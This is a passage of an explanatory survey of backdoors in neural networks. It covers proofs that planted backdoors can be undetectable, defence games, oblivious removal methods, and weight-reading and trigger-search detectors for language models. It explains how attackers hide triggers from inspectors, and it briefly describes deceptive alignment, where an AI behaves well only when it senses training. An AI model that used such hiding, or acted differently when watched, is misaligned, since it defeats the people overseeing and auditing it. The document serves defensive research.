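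Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key holder's advantage by dividing the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between two inputs' outputs by the largest distance the key holder ever gets. This ratio grows roughly in proportion to 2^(*n*/*m*), which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, for a million inputs (*n*) and 1,000 sums (*m*). The ratio is smaller for larger and deeper networks. With a common Leaky ReLU setting, for example, each layer can reduce it by a factor of 100 or more, but the advantage is still enormous in a network with ten layers.

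The *total variation distance* between the distributions of tampered and honest networks is the largest difference that any test, however slow, can achieve between how often it flags tampered networks and how often it flags honest ones. Here, it is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the same example, that is √(1,000/1,000,000), or about 0.03. If a coin flip decides which kind of network the inspector gets, unlimited computation would raise the chance of a correct answer only from 50% to about 52%.

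The limit is nearly exact, since Bogdanov and colleagues also found an efficient test that performs about as well as the limit allows. An inspector cannot reach a confident verdict from one such network, but could do so from thousands by combining the weak evidence from each, if the inspector knew that either all or none of them were tampered with.

An attacker who chooses the pattern first is more likely to produce a first layer with many working patterns, in exact proportion to how many it has. Nearly all honest first layers have almost the same number, so the attacker's weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones. An inspector with unlimited time could list every working pattern, including the attacker's. But an honest network has a similar list, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the attacker's pattern from the others.

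Both networks therefore have colliding inputs, and they differ only in whether someone planted them and so knows a pattern that works. No analysis of the weights can reliably determine this. The attacker can show it by revealing *z*, which anyone can check by running the network on two inputs. An outsider could not have found *z* efficiently, so revealing it is good evidence that the person trained the network or got the pattern from someone who did. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using such patterns as a proof of ownership.

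### How colliding inputs differ from a trigger

The backdoors in earlier sections make a network do something it would not otherwise do. A colliding input instead differs a lot in total from the original input, yet the network gives almost the same output for both. Bogdanov and colleagues say this could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems, but the key holder can't use it to choose a harmful output.

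The harm depends on the application. Changing every pixel of a photo by one brightness level out of 256 is barely visible, and a network whose output stays the same after such a change is working well. In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, Bogdanov and colleagues made a larger change by scaling up the pattern. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers that another program could use to classify it. With 784 inputs and 256 sums, the network was far from the sizes at which the theorem becomes useful, since √(256/784) is 0.57 and 2^(784/256) is only about 8.

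An inspector with unlimited computing power can still find harmful outputs by running the network on every possible input. The proof shows only that the inspector may be unable to tell whether someone put them there. That matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the developer again, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network is safe to use.

### What the experiments add

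Bogdanov and colleagues also planted patterns in single layers with 100 inputs and tried to find equally good patterns without the key. The table below shows the combined size of the sums, where smaller is better. The last column shows the best result from three algorithms.

| Number of sums | Planted pattern | Best result without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
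| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted patterns are 200 to 400 million times better, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the advantage at roughly 10⁹. Both figures are much larger than the theorem guarantees at these sizes, where 2^(*n*/*m*) is 1,024 for ten sums and about 10 for thirty.

The guarantee against unlimited inspectors does not cover these experiments, because the planted patterns work far better than any pattern expected in an honest layer. With ten sums, an honest layer would contain fewer than 10⁻⁷⁰ equally good patterns on average, so an inspector who found one by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect the tampering, but they have not proved it. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual about the weights of a layer with thirty sums, but this is weak evidence because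 another efficient test might still detect the tampering.

If a pattern works so well that it makes the sums small enough, an old lattice algorithm called LLL can find it. In trials with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the planted sums were not too small. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to stop LLL in larger layers.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

The backdoors depend on different assumptions, and it matters in different ways if one of them fails.

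| Backdoor | Hidden from | Hardness assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Efficient testers with black-box access | One-way functions exist | Others could forge triggers |
| Random Fourier features | Efficient readers of the weights | Lattice problems | A reader could find the hidden direction |
| Random ReLU neurons | Efficient readers of the weights | Planted clique | A reader could find the hidden direction |
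| Obfuscated network | Efficient readers of the weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | A reader could see through the obfuscation |
| Colliding inputs | All readers, apart from a small margin | Lattice problems | Anyone could find collisions, but nobody could tell who planted them |

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 do not seem to affect the lattice assumption. The two companies say that the new post-quantum standards depend on different mathematical principles and do not share the weaknesses. Several of these standards are based on lattices, and an efficient method for finding short vectors in every lattice would threaten them too. If they are unaffected, that is some evidence that the assumption still holds.

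Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect the obfuscator of Jain and colleagues. Its security depends on four problems being hard, one of which concerns groups built from elliptic curves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which schemes are weak.

Anthropic had separately released results on lattices in November, and these bear more directly on the backdoors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, describes the main result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about *module lattices* in quasi-polynomial time. That is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. For *n* = 1,000, for example, an algorithm that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹.

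Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, and the new algorithm exploits that structure. The backdoor proofs use arbitrary lattices, which need not have it. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG notes that other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography that uses them.

The attack is not yet a practical threat to the structured kind either. Against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether this will make the standards easier to break.

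AI has already made such assumptions less certain. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic scheme, "nor are they expected to". In the same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. This affected no system in production, but the weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography already in use.

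An attacker who relies on computational hardness needs it to last as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights. If someone later finds an efficient way to solve lattice problems, an inspector could check a stored network's random Fourier features for a hidden direction. For colliding inputs within the theorem's limits, the same discovery would let the inspector find patterns that work, but not determine whether anyone had planted one.

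## When can a defender succeed against a hidden trigger?

Recognising a trigger when it arrives is easier than judging in advance whether a network has a backdoor. With unlimited computing time, a defender can nearly always recognise the trigger if the backdoor affects few enough inputs. Efficient defenders can do this for some kinds of function but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for neural networks in general. For some tasks, a defender can also get safe answers from a network without finding out whether it has a backdoor.

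### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines successful defence through a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class of functions that take *n* bits as input and output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a certain architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function *f* from the class and a distribution of inputs.
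2. Chance draws the trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *g* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, and the chance that it disagrees with *f* on a random input can be at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *g* with the trigger. The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution, but never sees the other function.
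5. The defender accepts or rejects the input. Accepting is right for *f*, and rejecting is right for *g*.

The class is *defendable* with, say, 99% confidence if some method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker. The defender judges a function and an input together because, as the previous section showed, it can be impossible to detect a hidden trigger from the function alone.

The second move keeps the attacker from choosing the trigger. Real attackers do choose their own triggers, but if the game allowed this, the defender would lose even very simple games. With the second move, the defender can win some of them. Suppose the functions are the 1,024 functions of ten bits that output 1 on exactly one input, and all inputs are equally likely. The trigger is almost certainly not the input on which the attacker's *f* outputs 1, so *f* outputs 0 on the trigger and *g* has to output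 1. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, and will be wrong in only about one game in a thousand.

Suppose the attacker sees *t* before choosing *f*. The attacker can choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on *t*, and a *g* that outputs 1 only on some other random input, so the backdoor removes an existing exception at *t*. Whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *g* with *t*, the function has its single 1 in a random place and almost always outputs 0 on the given input, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is instead drawn after the attacker has committed to *f*, this strategy is unavailable, and the attacker needs a way to insert a backdoor for almost any trigger.

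### With unlimited computing time

How well the defender can do depends on the flexibility of the class, measured by its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, take the functions that answer "yes" when a number is at least some threshold. Different thresholds give different answers for 3, but no threshold gives "yes" for 3 and "no" for 5. The same problem arises for any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1. For perceptrons with *n* input variables, it is *n* + 1.

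Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class with VC dimension *d*, the defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, where ε is the largest fraction of inputs on which the attacker can change the answer. Guessing wins with probability ½, and the attacker can always hold the defender to the larger of ½ and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2. The defender's best chance is therefore 1 − *d*ε, up to a constant factor in front of *d*ε, and never below ½. For perceptrons with 100 inputs, *d* is 101. If the attacker can change the answer on at most one input in a million, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If the attacker can change it on one in a hundred, the defender may do no better than guessing.

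The defender's method is to work out what the answer would be without the backdoor:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, and label them by running the suspect function.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict, from these examples alone, the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples and take the majority prediction. Reject the input if the suspect function gives a different answer.

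For the perceptrons with ε at one in a million, each round uses 200,000 examples, so the chance that a round includes an input on which *f* and *g* disagree is at most 20%. In the other rounds, every example has the answer of *f*, and the prediction matches *f* with an error rate of at most 0.05%. More examples per round would make the predictions more accurate, but would also make each round more likely to include altered answers. The majority vote removes most of the errors that altered answers cause.

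The method fails when ε is close to 1/*d*, because the attacker can then choose about *d* inputs on which functions in the class can give any combination of answers. If *f* gives random answers on these inputs and *g* changes the answer on the trigger, *g*'s answers also look random. The defender can't infer the correct answer on the trigger from the answers on the other inputs.

Even huge networks are defendable in this sense. A class with at most 2ᵇ functions has a VC dimension of at most *b*, since it cannot produce more than 2ᵇ combinations of answers. For networks with a billion 16-bit weights, *b* is 16 billion. Suppose such a network takes 128 input bits and has a backdoor that changes the answer on one of the 2¹²⁸ equally likely inputs. The defender's chance of being wrong is then less than 1 in 10²⁷, according to the bound.

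Christiano and colleagues also give a method that draws a random function from the class, favouring those that agree with the suspect function on most inputs, and checks whether the two functions give the same answer on the input being tested. This method does not relearn the function from examples. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, but they think it is more promising for real backdoors, because one might approximate it by making small random changes to a network's weights.

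### Learning as an efficient defence

The prediction algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. Replacing it with an efficient learning algorithm, if the class has one, makes the defence efficient. A class is *efficiently PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples of any function in the class to find, with high probability, a function that agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. The running time may grow polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

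Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if the attacker may change only a small enough share, ε, of the answers. The limit on ε is 1/*p*, where *p* is some polynomial in *n* and the reciprocal of the permitted failure rate. Perceptrons are one such class, because linear programming can efficiently find a perceptron that fits any data labeled by a perceptron.

A defender can succeed even when the functions cannot be learned efficiently, though the known example is artificial. It uses 2ⁿ functions whose answers all come from a huge table of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because the answers it has seen do not help it predict the rest. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no *g* that rarely differs from *f*, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

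Christiano and colleagues then let each function have one exception written into its description, which gives the attacker a way to plant a trigger. The defender only has to check whether the input is the exception. The table of coin flips is still exponentially large, so nobody could compute these functions efficiently. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table if one-way functions exist.

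### Why general networks have no efficient defence

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker can limit every efficient defender to barely more than a 50% chance of winning, while changing the circuit's output on only one input.

The attack relies on a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to compute outputs that look random to anyone without the key. If the function is *puncturable*, the key's owner can choose any input and make a punctured key that gives the correct output on every other input. The output on the chosen input still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

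The attacker's *f* is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. Once chance has drawn the trigger, the attacker builds *g* from a key damaged at *t* and one stored bit, the opposite of the right answer on *t*. The circuit outputs the stored bit on *t* and uses the damaged key on all other inputs. The attacker obfuscates this circuit too. The proof that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart goes from one to the other in three steps:

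1. Replace the fresh random input that comes with *f* by *t*. This makes no difference, since chance drew both from the same distribution and *f* does not depend on *t*.
2. Replace *f* by an obfuscated circuit that has the damaged key and the *right* answer stored for *t*. The two circuits compute the same function, so obfuscation hides the change (after padding them to the same size).
3. Flip the stored bit, which gives *g*. Without the full key, the right answer on *t* looks like a coin flip, so no efficient defender can tell that the stored bit is now wrong.

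The defender is given the trigger and can read the whole circuit, but still cannot efficiently tell that anything is wrong. With unlimited time, the defender could try every key until one matched the circuit on nearly all inputs, then use that key to compute the right answer. The result also applies to neural networks because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates, so an efficient defence for all polynomial-size networks would also defend Boolean circuits.

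Someone who knew the full key could easily defend this circuit. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the paper, concludes that seeing how a model was constructed could help, for example by watching for a backdoor to appear during training. His group studies backdoors as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and differently when it doesn't. The analogy is imperfect because nothing in ordinary training corresponds to drawing a trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues also find learning-based defences unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour.

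### A fast defence for decision trees

A defender can also look at how a function arrives at its answer. If the function is a decision tree and all inputs are equally likely, the defender can succeed just by counting how many different input bits the tree tests before it answers.

Take trees with 20 input bits and at most 22 leaves, which are the end points where the tree gives its answer. The attacker's original tree has three leaves:

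- Test *x*₁. If it is 0, output 0.
- If it is 1, test *x*₂ and output its value.

Suppose chance draws a trigger with *x*₁ = 0, so the original tree outputs 0. The attacker wants the answer 1 on this input only, and replaces the first leaf with a chain of tests:

- If *x*₁ is 0, compare *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on up to *x*₂₀ with the trigger, one at a time.
- Output 0 at the first mismatch, or 1 if every bit matches.

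The altered tree has 22 leaves and disagrees with the original on one input in 2²⁰ (about a million). It tests all 20 bits on the trigger, whereas the original never tests more than two. The defender runs the tree once on the input and rejects the input if the tree tested ten or more different bits.

This works against any other attack that changes only one answer in 2²⁰. A leaf that a tree reaches after testing *k* different bits receives one input in 2ᵏ. If the original tree tests *j* bits on the trigger and the altered tree tests *k*, then at least one input in 2^(*j* + *k*) reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, so *j* + *k* must be at least 20. If the original tree tests nine bits or fewer on the trigger, the altered tree must test at least 11.

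The attacker could start with an original tree that already has long paths, but random inputs rarely follow them. The tree has at most 22 leaves, and each leaf at the end of ten or more tests receives at most one input in 1,024. A random input reaches one of these leaves at most 2.1% of the time, so the defender wins at least 97.9% of games, whatever the attacker does.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it exploits the structure of the function in this way. The test needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, so it is faster than any learning algorithm could be. However, efficient algorithms can learn decision trees if they can choose the inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run it on any input. The test therefore does not show that decision trees are defendable but unlearnable.

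Unlikely paths are harder to spot in other functions. One might try to defend Boolean formulas by checking whether any logic gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this misses. With four bits, the original formula is "*x*₃ and *x*₄", and the altered one is

((*x*₁ or *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ or *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃,

where writing two terms side by side means "and". The two disagree only on (1, 1, 1, 0). The same pattern works for any number of bits, and every gate still receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The altered formula simplifies to "*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ or *x*₃*x*₄", which puts the trigger in plain view. A defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula first, and the obfuscation result implies that no efficient rewriting can expose every trigger in general circuits.

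### The missing natural example

No one knows of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls finding one a central theoretical challenge. Such a class would show that defenders can succeed where efficient learning fails, without relying on a table of coin flips.

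Christiano and colleagues suggest studying Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large unknown primes. Whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question. If they are, the defence would also cover all neural networks with a fixed number of layers, weights of limited length, and 0-or-1 inputs and outputs, because one can efficiently rewrite such networks as these circuits.

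*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) addresses a different case, in which the attacker plants the backdoor by adding bad examples to the training data. It argues that if ordinary training can learn to recognise the trigger from these examples, a defender can too, using no more examples than the attacker did. If the possible trigger tests form a class with VC dimension *d*, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly *d*/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The defender needs examples that show which inputs set off the backdoor, so the result mainly helps a defender who has the poisoned data. It also doesn't settle the open problem, because it applies only to triggers that ordinary training can learn to recognise.

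### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that make a network's answers safe without looking for a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you know they are there. The methods need only black-box access, so it doesn't matter how well an attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights.

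The idea comes from the 1980s, when computer scientists found ways to get correct answers from unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts modulo 100 (it keeps only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of problems. To compute 38 + 47, you can pick a random number, say 64, and do three other calculations: 38 + 64 = 2, 47 − 64 = 83 and 2 + 83 = 85. The chance that all three are right is at least 55%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer.

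An attacker could defeat this version by corrupting every sum whose first number is 38, only 1% of all sums. To prevent this, the defender must make each query, on its own, look like an ordinary random input, whatever the user asks. The attacker then cannot spoil many queries without making the network inaccurate overall.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this for networks that predict a number from *n* inputs when the true answer is close to a linear function. Linear functions have the useful property that their values along any straight line change at a constant rate. The method estimates the answer at a point *p*, which the attacker may have chosen:

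1. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with *p*, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
2. Run the network on both points, and extend the straight line through the two answers to *p*.
3. Repeat this with new pairs of points, and take the median.

Suppose the two points lie at distances 8 and 10 from *p* in the same direction, and the network outputs 27 and 31. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the estimate at *p* is 27 − 16 = 11. A backdoor that makes the network output 500 at *p* doesn't change this estimate, because the method never runs the network there. A few pairs may include other corrupted points, but they don't distort the median as long as most pairs are good.

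Extending the line magnifies ordinary errors. If the two answers were 26.9 and 31.1 instead, the estimate would be 10.1, so errors of 0.1 in the answers would cause an error of 0.9 in the estimate. This gets worse with more inputs, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its surface. In a ball with 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If *p* is at the centre, both random points will usually be near the edge and close to each other, so a small error in either answer tilts the line a lot. In general, errors grow by a factor of about *n*.

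Spreading the points evenly along the line would reduce this error, but too many of them would fall near the centre, in a region so small that the attacker could corrupt all of it without noticeably lowering the network's accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that runs the network on slightly altered copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer, has a similar weakness, because an attacker can corrupt every point around the chosen input.

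The number of runs does not depend on *n*. The method needs no correctly labelled examples, while learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about *n*. If the noise in the true answers is random and not malicious, a refined version uses some labelled examples to reduce the growth in errors to about *n*⁰·⁹ and to prevent the attacker from pushing the answer up or down on average. A version for polynomials of degree *k* uses *k* + 1 points per line, but errors can grow by a factor of about (*nk*²)ᵏ.

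For some functions of bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how a defender can clean the whole network at once. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are on. If every nonzero weight in the true function is large, an accurate network must also have large weights on the same parities, even if it has a backdoor. An efficient algorithm can find these parities by querying the network. The defender then estimates their weights from trusted examples, which removes the attacker's influence.

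Recovering a clean network from a suspect one can take much less computation than training a new one. For example, the correct answer may depend on only log₂ *n* of the *n* input bits, such as ten out of about a thousand. Theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples. But if the suspect network is wrong on at most about one input in *n*², a defender can use it to recover a clean version in polynomial time.

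### What the defence assumes

The cleaned answers have to be accurate on average, and essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor. They need not match the true answer on every input. This is a different goal from winning the detection game, and the assumptions differ too:

| | Detection game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trigger? | Chance | The attacker |
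| Who picks the distribution of inputs and true answers? | The attacker | Nature |
| Access to the network | White-box | Black-box |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | Some, in certain versions |
| What the defender must produce | A verdict on the input | An answer that the attacker cannot control |

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker pick the trigger, which is more realistic, but in this setting their guarantee holds only if the true function has a known, simple form and inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region. The suspect network must also be accurate on most inputs, which a defender can check with a modest number of trusted examples. They also proved that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution.

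Few tasks that people give to large networks are close to linear. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from a lecture by Neekon Vafa, a co-author of the paper, lists among the open questions what mathematical structure this defence needs and whether natural language has anything like it. A defender would need a way to turn any prompt into several random-looking prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

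### When answers can be corrected but not checked

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against inputs that an attacker designs to make an honestly trained model fail. *Detection* must flag any input that the model gets wrong, while *mitigation* can either flag the input or answer it correctly. Both defences must flag ordinary inputs only rarely and use far fewer examples than the original training did.

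In classification, where each input has one correct answer, a detector can serve as a mitigator by returning the model's answer along with the flag. A mitigator can also serve as a detector by comparing its answer with the model's and flagging the input if they differ. This comparison doesn't work for tasks with many correct answers, such as writing an essay, because two good essays will almost always differ.

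Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Each input has a level of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level *k* is itself an input at level *k* + √*k* or higher. Producing an answer at a given level takes about that many training examples. Suppose a model has trained on 10,000 examples:

1. The attacker gives the model an easy input, then keeps feeding its answers back to it. The inputs get harder until the model fails, after at most a few hundred rounds.
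2. A mitigator can answer the input on which the model failed, because it is only slightly too hard. It needs on the order of √10,000 = 100 fresh examples.
3. A detector cannot recognise the input as too hard. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level, and the attacker encrypts the hard one too.

The model and the mitigator can still answer when the data is encrypted, because the scheme allows computation on encrypted data. The detector fails even if it can use polynomially more examples than training did. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a second task, in which the mitigator saves computing time instead of examples. Both results depend on several cryptographic assumptions, including that a special form of this encryption exists.

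These tasks are artificial, and the model's developer is honest in both. If the developer is the attacker, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent even for classification.

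## How well do tools that read weights work on real models?

Programs that read weights can predict a small network's accuracy and detect many backdoors that researchers have planted by known methods. They are less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor, and sometimes do worse than guessing. In large language models, detecting that something is wrong is easier than finding the backdoor's trigger.

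### Accuracy and training history

A model can learn to predict a network's properties from its weights if it is trained on a large collection of networks whose properties are known. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues used statistics of the weights to predict the accuracy of small networks without running them. Their predictions reached an R² of at least 0.98, so the variance of the errors was at most 2% of the variance in accuracy. If the networks' accuracies typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, predictions with an R² of 0.98 would typically be off by about 1.4 points.

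Schürholt and colleagues later trained models on populations of networks to learn compact descriptions of their weights, and by 2024 had extended this to more varied collections of networks. *Weight Oracles* cautions that these results come from small networks, and that nobody has verified that the weights of a large language model are as easy to read. Predicting accuracy from weights is also of limited use, because anyone with labelled test examples can measure accuracy by running the network.

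A network's training history is harder to learn by running the network. For language models, researchers often compare two sets of weights. Many published models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model further, so subtracting the original weights leaves only what the extra training changed. In 2025, Goel and colleagues trained models to describe such differences in words. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that this helps an auditor discover backdoors and other hidden behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model. The original must be trustworthy, since a backdoor already in it would cancel out.

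### A language model that reads weights

The Oxford researchers behind *Weight Oracles* wanted to find backdoors with no original to compare against. Their target networks are tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, which sort inputs of four words into ten classes. They feed each one to Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters:

1. They cut every weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers.
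2. A trained linear layer turns each row into 2,048 numbers, the format that Qwen uses internally for a word.
3. They add a label that identifies the matrix the row came from.
4. They attach a question in English, and Qwen picks a short answer from a fixed list.

They first checked whether Qwen could use weights in this form at all, by training it to simulate the target networks. When it had to compute a whole block of a network at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, the level achievable by ignoring that block's weights. When it only had to multiply by one weight matrix at a time, and ordinary code did the rest, it predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy.

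The audit used Qwen, trained to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons, how large its attention weights are and whether it has learned a shortcut for particular inputs. The training set contained about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate oddities such as added noise or oversized weights. None counted as backdoored, although some came close because they had learned to associate a certain word, anywhere in the input, with a certain class. The answers to 13 of the questions add up to a suspicion score.

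The usual measure of such a score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. If two backdoored networks score 5 and 2, and three clean ones score 1, 3 and 4, the backdoored network scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

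On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, with the trigger word always in first position, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.93. With the threshold set to catch 94% of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones. The researchers then tried four kinds of backdoor and compared the oracle with two simple statistics, the overall size of the weights and a measure of the attention weights:

| Backdoor | Overall size | Attention measure | Oracle |
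|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to keep telltale statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much fainter | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger word in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On the standard backdoor, a simple formula does at least as well as a language model with three billion parameters. The language model still works fairly well on the last two kinds, where the formula is close to guessing. But the faint backdoors are less effective, typically succeeding only 40% to 90% of the time.

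The attention measure works because the signal from a trigger in first position has to move to the last position, where these transformers choose a class. The *value* matrix picks out the information to send, and the *output* matrix writes it at the destination. A backdoor tends to create one dominant direction in these matrices, which raises the largest *singular value* relative to the others. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest makes up 40% of the total, whereas with 8, 1 and 1 it makes up 80%. The signal from a trigger in last position doesn't have to move, so it largely bypasses both matrices.

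The oracle's answers were about twice as sensitive to the value matrix in backdoored networks as in clean ones. But no single matrix is essential. Blanking out the output matrix lowered the AUROC the most, and by only 0.04.

The oracle seems to rely more on statistics of the weights than on what the network does. Starting its training from the version of Qwen that could simulate networks raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.97 on the standard backdoor but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.50 on the faint one. The oracle also isn't given the table that turns words into numbers, so it cannot name the trigger word. The method does not yet scale beyond a few million weights, because feeding in every row becomes impractical.

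### The TrojAI competitions

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored networks for many tasks, and research teams submitted detectors that had to classify networks the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives AUROCs for two ways of reading weights. One computes summary statistics, such as averages and singular values, and passes them to a standard classifier. The other trains a linear classifier on the most informative individual weights, using 120 to 238 example networks depending on the round.

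| Round | Summary statistics | Individual weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The summary statistics scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds on malware detection. These are strong results for methods that never run the network, but it is hard to predict from the task alone when they will fail.

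The linear classifier works best when all the networks started from the same pretrained model, because a given weight then plays a similar role in each of them. If training starts from random numbers, the same job can end up in a different neuron each time, so comparing weights position by position makes little sense. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size removes this problem but discards their positions. For networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. For one pretrained image network, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

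Backdoors can also be harder to detect in the weights of a large network, because many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor, while a small network needs larger and more conspicuous ones. Reese and colleagues found that reading weights worked best on smaller models with good reference sets. They conclude that *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It takes much more computation than reading weights. They also conclude that the traditional methods fail on large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

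### Looking for the trigger in a language model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a way to shrink that search. The scanner needs access to the weights, but it runs the model instead of analysing the numbers directly. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Prompt the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, and collect the text it produces. This text often contains pieces of the poisoned examples.
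2. Pick out the phrases that stand out.
3. Test each phrase for typical effects of a trigger. The model attends to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
4. Rank the phrases by how strongly they show these effects.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In some models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) activates the backdoor. This makes the defender's task easier than in the hardness proofs, where the triggers are cryptographic and an almost correct input does not activate the backdoor.

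Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors. It reports that the scanner is effective and has a low false positive rate, but gives no figures for either in its announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, is harder to reconstruct because the code differs each time.

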